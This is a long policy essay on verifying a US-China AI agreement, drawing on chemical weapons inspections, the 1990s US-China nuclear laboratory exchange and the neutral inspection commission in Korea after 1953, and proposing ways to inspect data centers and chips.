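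The US government must ask for the owner's consent before any inspection. If the owner refuses a routine visit, officials can seek an administrative warrant. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which follows another member's accusation that the United States has committed a violation, officials need a criminal search warrant, and a judge must find probable cause to issue one. If AI inspections followed the same rules, China might have evidence that made it worry about a computing cluster in Texas but didn't persuade an American judge to issue a warrant.

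Two other provisions give the United States more protection than the treaty does. Under the U.S. Code, the president may deny an inspection of any facility if it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The treaty lets a host hide secrets during a challenge inspection but not refuse the inspection. The law also forbids anyone to send samples from an American site to a laboratory abroad, although the treaty lets the OPCW use laboratories in other countries. Laboratories in the United States have held OPCW approval, so the samples could still be tested, but an accuser would have to trust results from American laboratories. If Congress wrote the same clauses into an AI law, China would surely claim the same privileges.

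### How China organises its side

China carries out the treaty through its 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, later amended, and a set of detailed rules. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does the daily work, and a joint meeting of ministries coordinates the reception of inspectors. Provinces have their own offices, as do some cities with large chemical industries. The industry ministry also oversees much of China's computing infrastructure, so it would be an obvious host for AI inspectors.

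China needs no special law to reject an inspector or provide escorts, because the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every host country both rights. The convention also lets the host's own staff take any samples and keep duplicates. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* describes a practice inspection in which the inspectors worked in English and spoke to their Chinese escorts through an interpreter. China would gain little from its own written version of the American national security exception, since its leadership can order the ministries to refuse a visit.

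### Nuclear sites from a list

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects far fewer places in either country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspectors, but exempts the United States, China and three other nuclear-armed members. The United States and China volunteered to accept inspections under agreements that took effect in 1980 and 1989, respectively. Each government gives the agency a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

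The International Atomic Energy Agency has chosen to inspect very few of the sites that the two countries have made eligible. The American list has included more than 200 sites, but in recent years inspections have centered on one store of surplus plutonium in South Carolina. In China, the agency has chosen a power reactor at Qinshan, a small experimental reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant built with Russian technology. The agency has a limited budget, and it learns little by confirming that a power station makes no bombs when the country may legally make them elsewhere. The United States offered to accept inspections largely to show West Germany and Japan that their nuclear industries wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

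A voluntary offer would make a poor AI agreement for the same reason. The host would list only the clusters it didn't mind showing, and inspectors could visit all of them and still miss a forbidden training run elsewhere. Such an offer could still be a useful first step, because both governments could practise receiving inspectors at sites where little was at stake.

The American law on these visits, passed in 2006, bars inspectors from countries that Washington has designated as sponsors of terrorism, a list that has never included China. As further precautions, the law requires American officials to stay with the inspectors at all times, every agency with secrets at a site to examine it before the government declares it, and counterintelligence specialists to reassess the sites at least every five years.

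### When one state accuses another

Nationality matters most in a challenge inspection, which takes place when one state accuses another of a violation. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, bars nationals of both states from the inspection team. If the United States accused China, an American inspector might be too eager to find a violation and a Chinese inspector too eager to miss it, so all the inspectors would come from third countries.

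The accuser may ask to send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The host should normally accept the observer but may refuse, and the final report must record any refusal. The observer can contact their embassy throughout the inspection, go to the edge of the site with the inspectors, and enter as far as the host allows. The inspectors must keep the observer informed and consider any recommendations, but they needn't follow them. For example, an American observer could stand outside a Chinese factory and suggest where inspectors from third countries should look.

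This compromise has never been tested in practice. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although governments accused each other of violations during that time. A request is a public accusation, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The treaty also guards against frivolous requests by letting three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council stop an inspection within 12 hours.

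### A visit to an ink factory

Under managed access, a host may shield its secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. A hypothetical ink factory in Louisiana that uses 40 tons a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent one chemical step away from mustard gas, would be open to inspection, as is any plant that uses more than 10 tons of it a year.

The OPCW notifies the State Department, which normally has six hours to tell the company about the inspection and give it the inspectors' names. If the company wants help, a Commerce Department team arrives before the inspectors. As BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* recommends, staff remove sensitive papers from the offices, cover equipment that would reveal how the ink is made, log off the computers and plan a route around the most secret areas.

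The inspectors arrive and hear a briefing of up to three hours, then drive around the site. After that they have 96 hours to check whether the company declared its thiodiglycol correctly and whether any has gone toward making weapons. They follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reaction vessels. They note anything that would be strange in an ink factory, such as decontamination equipment or shelters against gas, and ask the company to explain it.

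The inspectors then go through the accounts. Suppose the factory started the year with 5 tons and received 41, for a total of 46. If it used 40 and has 6 left in the tanks, the figures balance. If 3 tons are missing, the company must account for them, perhaps as waste or residue in the drums. The inspectors also pick individual production batches and compare them with the yearly totals. According to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, the records stay at the site unless the company agrees otherwise.

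Chemical inspectors in the United States can interview workers only with American officials present, and those officials may object to a question as irrelevant. If the inspectors want photographs, the host takes them and each side keeps a copy. In a challenge inspection, the host can limit the analysis of a sample to whether banned chemicals are present, so that the results don't reveal the recipe. If the host keeps a machine covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the machine has no part in the suspected violation. For example, the host might lift a corner of the cover or admit a single inspector.

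During the visit, the inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats. American police can't arrest them or search their papers, and they may send coded messages to The Hague. After they leave, they remain immune for anything they did as part of the job. If an inspector commits a crime, the OPCW's director-general can waive the immunity. China owes visiting inspectors the same protection, which is much more than the American engineer in Hangzhou would have with only a permit.

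### From the factory to the data center

The routine would work well for counting chips. The company could cover its screens and cooling equipment, and inspectors could choose racks at random instead of opening all of them, so the host wouldn't know which ones to prepare. If 5 percent of the racks in a large cluster didn't match the declared inventory, a random sample of 60 would catch at least one about 95 percent of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95^60, or roughly 0.05.

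Part of the accounting could carry over to AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for 100 days provides 240 million chip-hours, and the company could declare how many went to training, to serving customers and to standing idle. But inspectors would have no material left to measure afterward. Unlike a chemical plant, which leaves residue in its pipes and drains, a chip keeps no trace of past work once someone has cleared its memory. Inspectors would have to rely on logs that the company could rewrite, unless they could compare those logs with records the company didn't control.

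A yes-or-no test like the one for banned chemicals may also be possible for AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

An AI inspector would learn much less from a partial view than a chemical inspector does. A chemist who looks through a doorway can often tell a warehouse from a room full of reaction vessels. An AI inspector at the door of a classified hall would see racks of servers, which look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or processing payrolls.

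Challenge inspections are also too slow for software. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country and can then keep it out of the site for up to 108 hours, a total of about five days. During that time, the inspectors can watch the exits and log the vehicles that leave. A company could send a model out over the network in far less time, and inspectors watching the exits would not see it. An AI agreement would need someone to monitor or cut the network links as soon as the host received notice.

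American companies might resist even if these problems had solutions. The chemical industry supported its treaty and helped to design the inspections. But in 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, which *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes to concern about proprietary information. An AI company resembles a biotechnology firm more than a chemical plant, because most of its value lies in research. The American law on chemical inspections generally excludes research data (U.S. Code), and under the same exclusion an AI inspector would generally not see training logs.

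Model weights cause the greatest difficulty because a rival who copies them has the model, while one who steals notes on a chemical plant still has to build the plant. Testing weights in a foreign laboratory would also mean handing over the model, whereas testing a sample of ink there is harmless. The American ban on exporting samples weakens the chemical treaty, but a similar ban on exporting weights would be reasonable for both countries.

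The inspectors' immunity would need to change for the same reason. If a host can't search an inspector's papers, it can't find a drive hidden among them. The chemical treaty is stricter about equipment than papers, and lets the host check the identity of every device that enters or leaves the country. An AI agreement could go further and require any device that stores data to stay at the site, while still protecting inspectors from arrest. The host would then have no reason to detain an inspector to protect its model weights.

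## The exchange between US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s

American and Chinese specialists would first have to work out together how to inspect AI, whereas chemical weapons inspectors have a treaty that tells them what to check and how. Scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, when they met to work on guarding nuclear material and checking compliance with treaties. Nobody has traced the loss of any secret to the exchange, but a spy scandal ended it after about four years.

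### Who took part

The laboratories had been in contact since the late 1970s, and at first China showed its visitors much more than it saw in return. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recounts this history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, walked through the tunnels of China's test site at Lop Nur and took rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. Five more Americans visited in 1990, three of whom had ties to intelligence work. What the visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese nuclear tests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). When a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Energy Department, which owns the American laboratories, refused.

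In July 1994 the State Department asked for regular scientific contacts with China. China was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the US government wanted Chinese scientists to understand how governments could check compliance with such a treaty. It also worried about thefts of uranium and plutonium, after seeing how poorly Russia guarded its stocks when the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1995 the directors of the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, proposed joint work to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy accepted, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute near Beijing, also took part.

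Hecker had hoped to include basic science and the safety of the weapons themselves, but the State Department limited the program to arms control and the protection of nuclear material. Even at the program's peak, the American side paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each laboratory. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's share of the work, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that each country covered its own costs and no American money went to China.

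### What each side could see

The fullest account of the controls on the exchange is a chapter by Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). A group of officials from the White House and the State, Energy and Defense Departments approved every topic in advance. Chinese visitors could enter some unclassified parts of the laboratories with an escort. They stayed out of the fenced areas where classified work took place, except for the director's office, which they could visit as a matter of protocol. Counterintelligence staff at Livermore checked the visitors' backgrounds. They also briefed American scientists before each trip to China and questioned them afterwards. In China the Americans moved as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

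Chinese institutes set limits too. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the tremors from mining in both countries, which would have helped scientists tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because, according to Prindle, it feared the data would let outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. AI companies could have a similar worry. Inspectors who want to recognise a training run from its power use would need records of real runs to practise on, and those records would reveal something about models the companies had already built.

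Friendly visits also revealed little about what the hosts were doing elsewhere. In the first week of October 1994, the academy's head, Hu Side, hosted Hecker at its sites around Mianyang, in Sichuan, where scientists talked about maintaining weapons once testing stopped. That week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur.

### The 1998 demonstration

On 21 July 1998 the two sides opened a model storeroom for nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, about 45 kilometres southwest of Beijing. The storeroom was meant to show Chinese officials and plant managers how modern equipment could detect theft, including by employees. According to Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, China had relied mostly on guards, fences and the loyalty of its staff.

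Anyone entering the storeroom had to pass card readers and a device that recognised hand shapes. Motion detectors and cameras monitored the room, and radiation detectors at the exit could detect material being carried out. Staff tracked the stock with barcodes and put on seals that would show tampering. They could also check a container's contents without opening it by measuring its radiation. China provided the building, the fence and the instruments for those measurements, and the United States provided most of the rest. The scientists published a handbook on the methods in English and Chinese.

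Using a civilian institute's storeroom avoided most of the secrecy problem. The storeroom held real nuclear material, but the Americans didn't learn how China stored material for its weapons. Engineers could test AI inspections in a similar way, without either side opening a working data center. They could build a small cluster, use it to train a model whose design is already public, and test ways to count the chips and check the logs.

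Late in 1998 the joint steering committee chose its next projects, some of which resembled inspection work. The scientists planned to discuss a tabletop exercise in which they would talk through an on-site inspection under the test ban treaty. They also wanted to use one of the storeroom's techniques at a working fuel plant in China, and to study how governments could verify a halt in making material for bombs. They never got to carry out these plans.

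### The Cox report and Wen Ho Lee

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also took up security at the weapons laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with a classified Chinese document that contained details of the W-88, a warhead carried on American submarines. The committee finished its secret report in January 1999 and released a censored version on 25 May. It concluded that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and would use it in its next generation of weapons.

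On 6 March the New York Times had reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government had announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen born in Taiwan who worked there. Investigators suspected Lee of passing secrets to China, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. In December they charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for his treatment. The New York Times later admitted flaws in its coverage. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

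The exchange collapsed before the Cox report became public. In February 1999 Chinese institutes began to postpone visits and joint work. Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. China then cut off contact with the US laboratories for several years.

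In October 1999, Congress closed the non-public parts of the national laboratories to citizens of countries on the Energy Department's sensitive list, including China, until officials certified that security had improved. The energy secretary could grant exceptions, and later visitors from those countries needed a background check. The 2024 ban on Chinese citizens at the weapons laboratories is a stricter successor to these rules.

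### Does contact itself transfer technology?

The committee accepted that the exchange's official discussions were supposed to stay within arms control and nuclear accounting. But it argued that, without stealing a file, Chinese scientists could meet Americans outside those discussions, learn who knew what, and decide whom to target later. It also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such visits against their benefits.

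Johnston and colleagues, writing for a Stanford University research center, replied that the committee had ignored the controls and produced no evidence that secrets had passed through the exchange. They also objected that readers couldn't tell how much China had stolen and how much it had worked out alone or read in public sources. Some of these critics had a stake in the dispute, since Di Capua handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and the volume's editor, Michael May, had once directed that laboratory. But nobody has since produced evidence of a leak through the exchange, and Busch wrote in 2002 that the program had been cleared of any part in the scandal. The Chinese document on the W-88 was dated 1988, years before the exchange started, which counts against the accusation but doesn't rule out a leak during the looser visits of the 1980s.

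In April 1999, a panel led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the intelligence agencies' damage assessment and confirmed the committee's finding that China had obtained American weapons secrets by spying. The secrets included at least basic design information on the W-88 and had probably sped up China's weapons work. But the panel thought it more likely that China had used them to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from espionage and how much from publications, its own research or contact with foreign scientists. It advised the government to study the laboratory contacts separately and noted that they might have value for safety and nonproliferation.

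Cox's argument about contact is most convincing in the part of the report on satellites. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped explain why Chinese rockets carrying their satellites had failed, and passed on technical information without seeking government approval. Loral later paid $14 million over this, and Hughes $32 million. Lewis Franklin, who wrote the Stanford chapter on missiles, doubted that the details had improved China's missiles much, but he accepted that Chinese engineers could learn from watching Westerners investigate a failure rigorously. Similarly, if an AI inspector asked why a training run had crashed, a helpful engineer might, without noticing, teach the inspector how to investigate such failures.

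Hecker thinks the exchange was the right policy but concedes that the Chinese visitors learned something. He believes they came mainly to find out how American laboratories worked, and cared less about the details of particular weapons. The academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large experimental facilities and its own graduate school. Ending the exchange could not have kept this knowledge from China, because scientists returning from American universities brought much of it with them. But when the exchange ended, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about China's weapons program.

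### What the two countries resumed

In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that the academy wanted to work with the American laboratories again. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's weapons research, insisted that the Energy Department first state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian would not give way, partly because the Cox report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose friends and relatives now suspected them of copying American work. The two sides never agreed on the wording, and the exchange between the weapons laboratories did not resume.

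The United States did work with China's civilian institutes. In 2005 the two governments staged a larger, $6 million demonstration at the same institute near Beijing, according to SpaceWar's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). They also improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near 2008 Olympic venues. Under a 2011 agreement, they created a nuclear security center in Beijing, which opened on 18 March 2016 and trains specialists from China and its neighbours. Hecker is confident that the civilian work made Chinese nuclear material safer, but can't tell how much of that work reached the military sites.

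Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and resumed meeting with the academy's specialists as an academic. After 2013 China restricted the specialists' foreign travel, so the group met mostly in Beijing, where it worked on problems such as nuclear terrorism. A university could therefore keep experts talking when the laboratories couldn't, although it had no nuclear sites to show them.

### Proposals for an exchange on AI

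In September 2026, nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and James McKeon proposed an "expert verification exchange" for AI. Their article in *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026), argues that politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technology did, and that experts should do the technical work before leaders want an agreement. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. The two governments used what they learned to finish the verification rules for an earlier treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, which came into force in 1990.

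Camp and Bachman (2025), both at Sandia, made a related suggestion the year before in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They want more engineers and scientists to join unofficial talks with China, and want the American national laboratories to help organise the talks. Sandia has the experience to help, but the 2024 ban would make it hard to host Chinese guests there. The AI industry has also shown some interest. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026), leading figures from the major AI developers asked Washington on 28 July to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

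An exchange would need topics that don't help a rival build stronger models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for such topics by assessing the risks of cooperation. Joint research might make everyone's AI more capable or help one side catch up. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as safety research and also made models more useful. Joint tests of what models know about biological or nuclear weapons could expose state secrets, and a partner could hide a back door in jointly built software. The paper finds that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable.

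That finding is plausible, because a method for checking chips or logs doesn't make a model more capable. Verification research still carries a risk, since anyone who helps design a check also learns its weaknesses. The partners could reduce this risk by relying on methods that work even when the host understands them, such as inspecting racks chosen at random.

Some of this work could start without exposing anyone's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested a way to analyse private data from several organisations. According to Lawfare, every party could inspect the code before it ran, and none had to show its data to the others. American and Chinese engineers could repeat the test with invented training logs.

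### Avoiding the fate of the 1990s exchange

Keeping an AI exchange away from valuable secrets would protect it better than tighter security alone. The laboratory exchange had escorts, background checks and approval for every topic, and it still collapsed over a leak that nobody traced to it. Chinese engineers who met their American counterparts inside a leading AI company would be suspects if its model weights were later stolen. If they met at a university or a purpose-built test site and used only published models, there would be no secret weights for them to take.

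The partners should also address the committee's fairest complaint, that nobody had weighed the risks and benefits. An independent panel could do this before the first meeting and again each year, and send its findings to Congress. Both sides could keep an agreed list of what they had shown each other, so that later investigators wouldn't have to rely on the participants' memories.

Chinese participants would need written permission from Beijing that names the topics they may discuss, because of the new limits on travel by AI specialists. As a further precaution, suggested by General Qian's demand, both governments could state at the start, in the same words, that the work is lawful and serves their interests. Such a statement would be much harder to sign after a scandal.

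None of this would stop a determined committee in Congress. A recent House report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting research partnerships strengthen China's military, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox report. An AI exchange would begin under the same suspicion, so it would need an early result that its defenders could point to. When the Cox report appeared, the nuclear scientists had only one model storeroom, a handbook, a few workshops and a list of plans to show for their work.

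## Neutral inspectors in Korea after the 1953 armistice

Four decades before the laboratory exchange, American and Chinese commanders agreed to let officers from other countries check whether either side was building up its forces in Korea. The inspections lasted less than three years.

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The United States led the United Nations Command, which defended South Korea, and China sent troops it called volunteers to help the North. On 27 July 1953, the American general in charge of the Command signed an armistice with the commanders of the North Korean army and the Chinese volunteers. The armistice stopped the fighting without settling the war, and South Korea refused to sign it.

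### What the armistice banned

The armistice agreement (*Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand*, 1953, in "The World and Japan" Database) was meant to freeze both armies at their existing strength. Paragraph 13(c) banned reinforcements, though each side could bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month to replace those who left. Paragraph 13(d) banned additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. A side could replace a worn-out gun only with one of the same type and effectiveness. All replacement troops and equipment had to pass through ten named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and each side had to report every shipment.

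The Command originally wanted the two sides to inspect each other without restriction. The northern side refused and in December 1951 proposed inspectors from neutral countries who would work only at the ports of entry, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023). The Command accepted. So China and North Korea rejected American inspectors but were willing to admit inspectors from third countries. However, all the inspections would take place in Korea, so neither China nor the United States was opening its own territory.

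The armistice brought the rivals' own nationals together for some narrower tasks. Joint observer teams, with half their officers from each side, could investigate violations in the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide between the armies. For about two months, Red Cross teams with equal numbers from each side could visit prisoner-of-war camps, so Chinese Red Cross staff could enter camps run by the United Nations Command.

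### Who counted as neutral

The Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway as inspecting countries, and the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Command would not accept the Soviet Union, and in May 1952 the two sides agreed to drop Norway and the Soviet Union, leaving two countries each.

The armistice defined neutral nations as those whose "combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". This definition ignored whose wishes a country's government was likely to follow. Sweden qualified, although it had sent a field hospital to support the United Nations Command. So did Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose communist governments were allied with the Soviet Union. Even the Soviet Union could have claimed to qualify, because it kept secret that its pilots had fought in the war.

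In August 1952, before Switzerland agreed to take part, its foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, warned his colleagues that the country would be the neutral of the United States and the United Nations, and so of one of the warring parties. The following April, his department wrote to Washington that Switzerland would act for both sides, regardless of which had nominated it.

### Twenty teams and no casting vote

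Each of the four countries appointed a senior officer to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which met near Panmunjom, in the demilitarised zone. The commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present. Its presidency rotated and nobody had a casting vote, so it could not decide anything if the pairs disagreed.

The twenty inspection teams were split the same way. Each had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries, and even a sub-team of two had to include one from each. Ten teams were stationed at the ports of entry: Inchon, Pusan, Kunsan, Taegu and Kangnung in the South, and Sinuiju, Manpo, Sinanju, Hungnam and Chongjin in the North. The other ten, the mobile teams, waited near Panmunjom to investigate violations reported elsewhere. Either side could request an investigation, but neither could have more than half of the mobile teams sent out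 at once.

Some of the rules would suit an AI agreement. Inspectors had the same immunities as diplomats. They could look at weapons closely enough to tell whether a side was adding to its stock, but had no right to examine secret designs. The rule on disagreements within a team was less helpful. A dissenting officer could submit a separate report, but the armistice treated it as "informational only".

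The commission first met on 1 August 1953. The delegations consisted of 75 Swedes, 96 Swiss, and 300 men each from Poland and Czechoslovakia, which brought their own supply and communications staff (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*).

### Apples and scrap metal in the North

The teams that went north that August found little to inspect. Only Manpo and Sinuiju, both on the Chinese border, had even limited traffic. The inspectors had to give two hours' notice, could check only the shipments that North Korea announced, and could not see original documents. They examined about four trains a week at Manpo, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. In November the head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, toured two railway stations at Sinuiju and saw boxes of apples and some scrap.

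The Command believed weapons were entering the North by other routes. Grafström thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

Mobile teams were meant to fill that gap. On 12 October 1953 the Command asked for one to visit an airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border, because it had intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in crated jet fighters. The Polish and Czechoslovak members questioned whether such a shipment was possible and argued that a side could refuse a mobile team, although the armistice gave neither side that right. They also complained of a formal mistake in the request, so the commission had to check the request against the original wording.

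When the team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no crates. There were evidently fighters at the base, because the members then argued about when the fighters had arrived. The Swiss member asked for the base's flight records, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war, which would have made them legal. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign, so the commission sent no joint report.

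### Restrictions and spying charges in the South

The Command let inspectors see much more at first, and reported its large troop rotations and replacements of equipment. Even so, Grafström complained in November 1953 that it handled its reports carelessly, which made the statistics hard to assess. From April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions like those in the North. It stopped showing original documents and allowed inspections of troop rotations only on application.

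Fritz Real wrote in January 1957, after leading the Swiss delegation, that by 1956 the obstruction was mainly in the South (*Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real*; Real, 2023). The Command said it was protecting inspectors from clashes with South Koreans, and it had handed much of the work at the ports to South Korean services. It sometimes offered inspectors a view from a helicopter instead of a ground inspection. Real found these limits hard to reconcile with the armistice. To his surprise, the Polish and Czechoslovak members rarely complained, which he attributed to their wish to keep the commission going no matter what.

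South Korea had disliked the commission from the start and didn't consider it neutral. The Americans also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of spying. Jonsson quotes James Lee, a former adviser to the Command, as saying that they often gathered intelligence in the South while vetoing inspections in the North. Jonsson doesn't describe a proven case. The accusation is plausible, since the inspectors' job was to watch American troops and weapons arrive, and anything they learned would have interested the Soviet Union. Around New Year 1955, the South Korean police chief urged them to leave "peacefully" because he could not guarantee their safety.

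### How the inspections ended

Sweden and Switzerland wanted to wind down the commission, but did not want to look like American agents by leaving on American terms. Paul Mohn, the Swedish member, called for abolishing it in April 1954. That December the Swedish ambassador told the United Nations that it made little sense to keep so many qualified people in a job they couldn't do. In 1955 Sweden proposed withdrawing the teams from the ports and keeping only an office to analyse reports. The four countries agreed on a smaller cut, and by September three port teams remained on each side.

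On 9 April 1956, China sent the United Nations Command's member governments a note proposing a conference on Korean unification and the withdrawal of foreign troops. China held that the difficulties of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission depended on those larger questions. The governments replied in May that the commission's problems could be dealt with separately. In their note, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956), they accused the northern side of bringing in troops and supplies by unapproved routes while the commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked investigations. They also called the presence of those members in the South an unfair burden.

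On 31 May the Command's representative, General Robert Gard, announced that it would "provisionally suspend" the inspections in the South for as long as the northern side failed to comply. He pointed out that the North had submitted 162 reports on weapons shipments, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the Command had submitted 1,969 over the same period. That gap is suspicious, but it does not prove a violation, because the North may have had less to report if it brought in fewer weapons.

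The northern side accused the Command of breaking the armistice and demanded that it withdraw its announcement. But the northern side wanted to keep the commission, and agreed to move the port teams to Panmunjom temporarily. The Swiss tried to arrange a withdrawal that both sides would accept. They ran out of time on the evening of 8 June, when Gard wrote that the suspension would take effect the next day. The commission met after midnight and recalled all six teams.

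Real protested that the Command had not shown even minimal international courtesy. His Swedish colleague, on instructions from Stockholm, did not criticise the Command. Dutch diplomats told Washington that the decision was hasty and that it had not done enough to win agreement to the Swedish plan, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*.

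The suspension was legally doubtful, since the armistice required both sides to agree to any change. In August the Command defended the suspension as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Real doubted that the commission had enough information to judge whether this justification was valid. After almost three years of work, the inspectors could not say whether the main accusation was true.

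Gard had left the ban on new weapons in place. On 21 June 1957 another American general, Homer Litzenberg, told the northern side that the Command no longer considered itself bound by it, as Time's *KOREA* reported. The Command said it would resume compliance once the military balance was restored and the North had shown that it meant to obey the armistice. China and North Korea called the announcement invalid and accused the United States of turning the South into a nuclear base. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had said in May that atomic warheads would go to South Korea, and the first nuclear weapons arrived in 1958. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to condemn the decision. The Swedish and Swiss members said this was outside its mandate, and the commission took no action.

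### What survived

The commission stayed at Panmunjom with a much smaller staff and mainly evaluated troop rotation reports that it could no longer check. It was more useful as a way for the two sides to communicate. After North Korea seized the American intelligence ship Pueblo in 1968, the Polish and Czechoslovak members used their contacts in the North to try to mediate.

After the Cold War ended, the northern side no longer had a reason to trust the countries it had nominated. North Korea expelled the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, after Czechoslovakia split, and the Polish one in 1995. The Swedes and Swiss are still at Panmunjom. *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a page on a website about Korean medals, quotes the Swedish armed forces as saying that the commission has contact with the South but not with the North.

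### Was the commission's make-up to blame?

The equal split gave each side a veto over what the inspectors could find. The Polish and Czechoslovak members voted together, so if Switzerland abstained, they outvoted Sweden by two to one. The Swiss disliked having to keep opposing them to restore the balance, and came to look like advocates for one side, according to Zala and colleagues. Once the Command had banned inspections in the South, the Swedish and Swiss members turned down a northern request too. The U.S. Department of State's *CINCUNC Views on NNSC and Paragraph 13(d) of the Korean Armistice Agreement* records that in November 1956 they refused to send a team after an incident involving an F-51 fighter.

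A fifth member could have broken the ties. The armistice created a separate commission for prisoners of war who did not want to go home, made up of the same four countries and India, which chaired it. When its members disagreed about using force on prisoners, India sided with Sweden and Switzerland against Poland and Czechoslovakia. Chinese radio then attacked India, Sweden and Switzerland. The side that loses a vote may stop regarding the deciding member as neutral.

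The parties' wish to rearm may have mattered more than who sat on the commission. In January 1955 the Command's top general asked the Pentagon to abolish the commission and end the limits on both troops and weapons. According to Zala and colleagues, Washington feared that if it strengthened its forces, the commission would have to record an American violation. Real also thought the suspension had mainly military motives, and noted that most of the charges against the Polish and Czechoslovak members concerned events before the second half of 1955. South Korea's change of mind is stronger evidence. It had wanted the commission gone, but began to value it in 1957, once the ban on new weapons no longer applied. The same four countries were still on the commission, so its membership cannot have been South Korea's only objection.

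The wish to rearm therefore explains why the inspections ended better than the split does, though the split partly explains why they achieved so little before then. If all four members had been Swedish, they would still have been stuck at five quiet ports in the North, but they could have sent a team to Uiju sooner and reported that the base commander had refused to show his records. North Korea would then have had to answer a finding by inspectors it had accepted, instead of an accusation from its enemy.

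An AI agreement could avoid some of these faults. Either government could have the right to send a team to a suspicious data center without a vote, and inspectors who disagreed could file separate reports of equal standing. The two governments could also choose every inspector jointly, although either could then delay the choice. They would need a stricter test of neutrality than the one used in Korea, because almost any country would pass that test today, including American allies that depend on American chips. Later monitoring missions in Vietnam and Ukraine were made up differently, and their records help show which countries might be suitable to provide AI inspectors.

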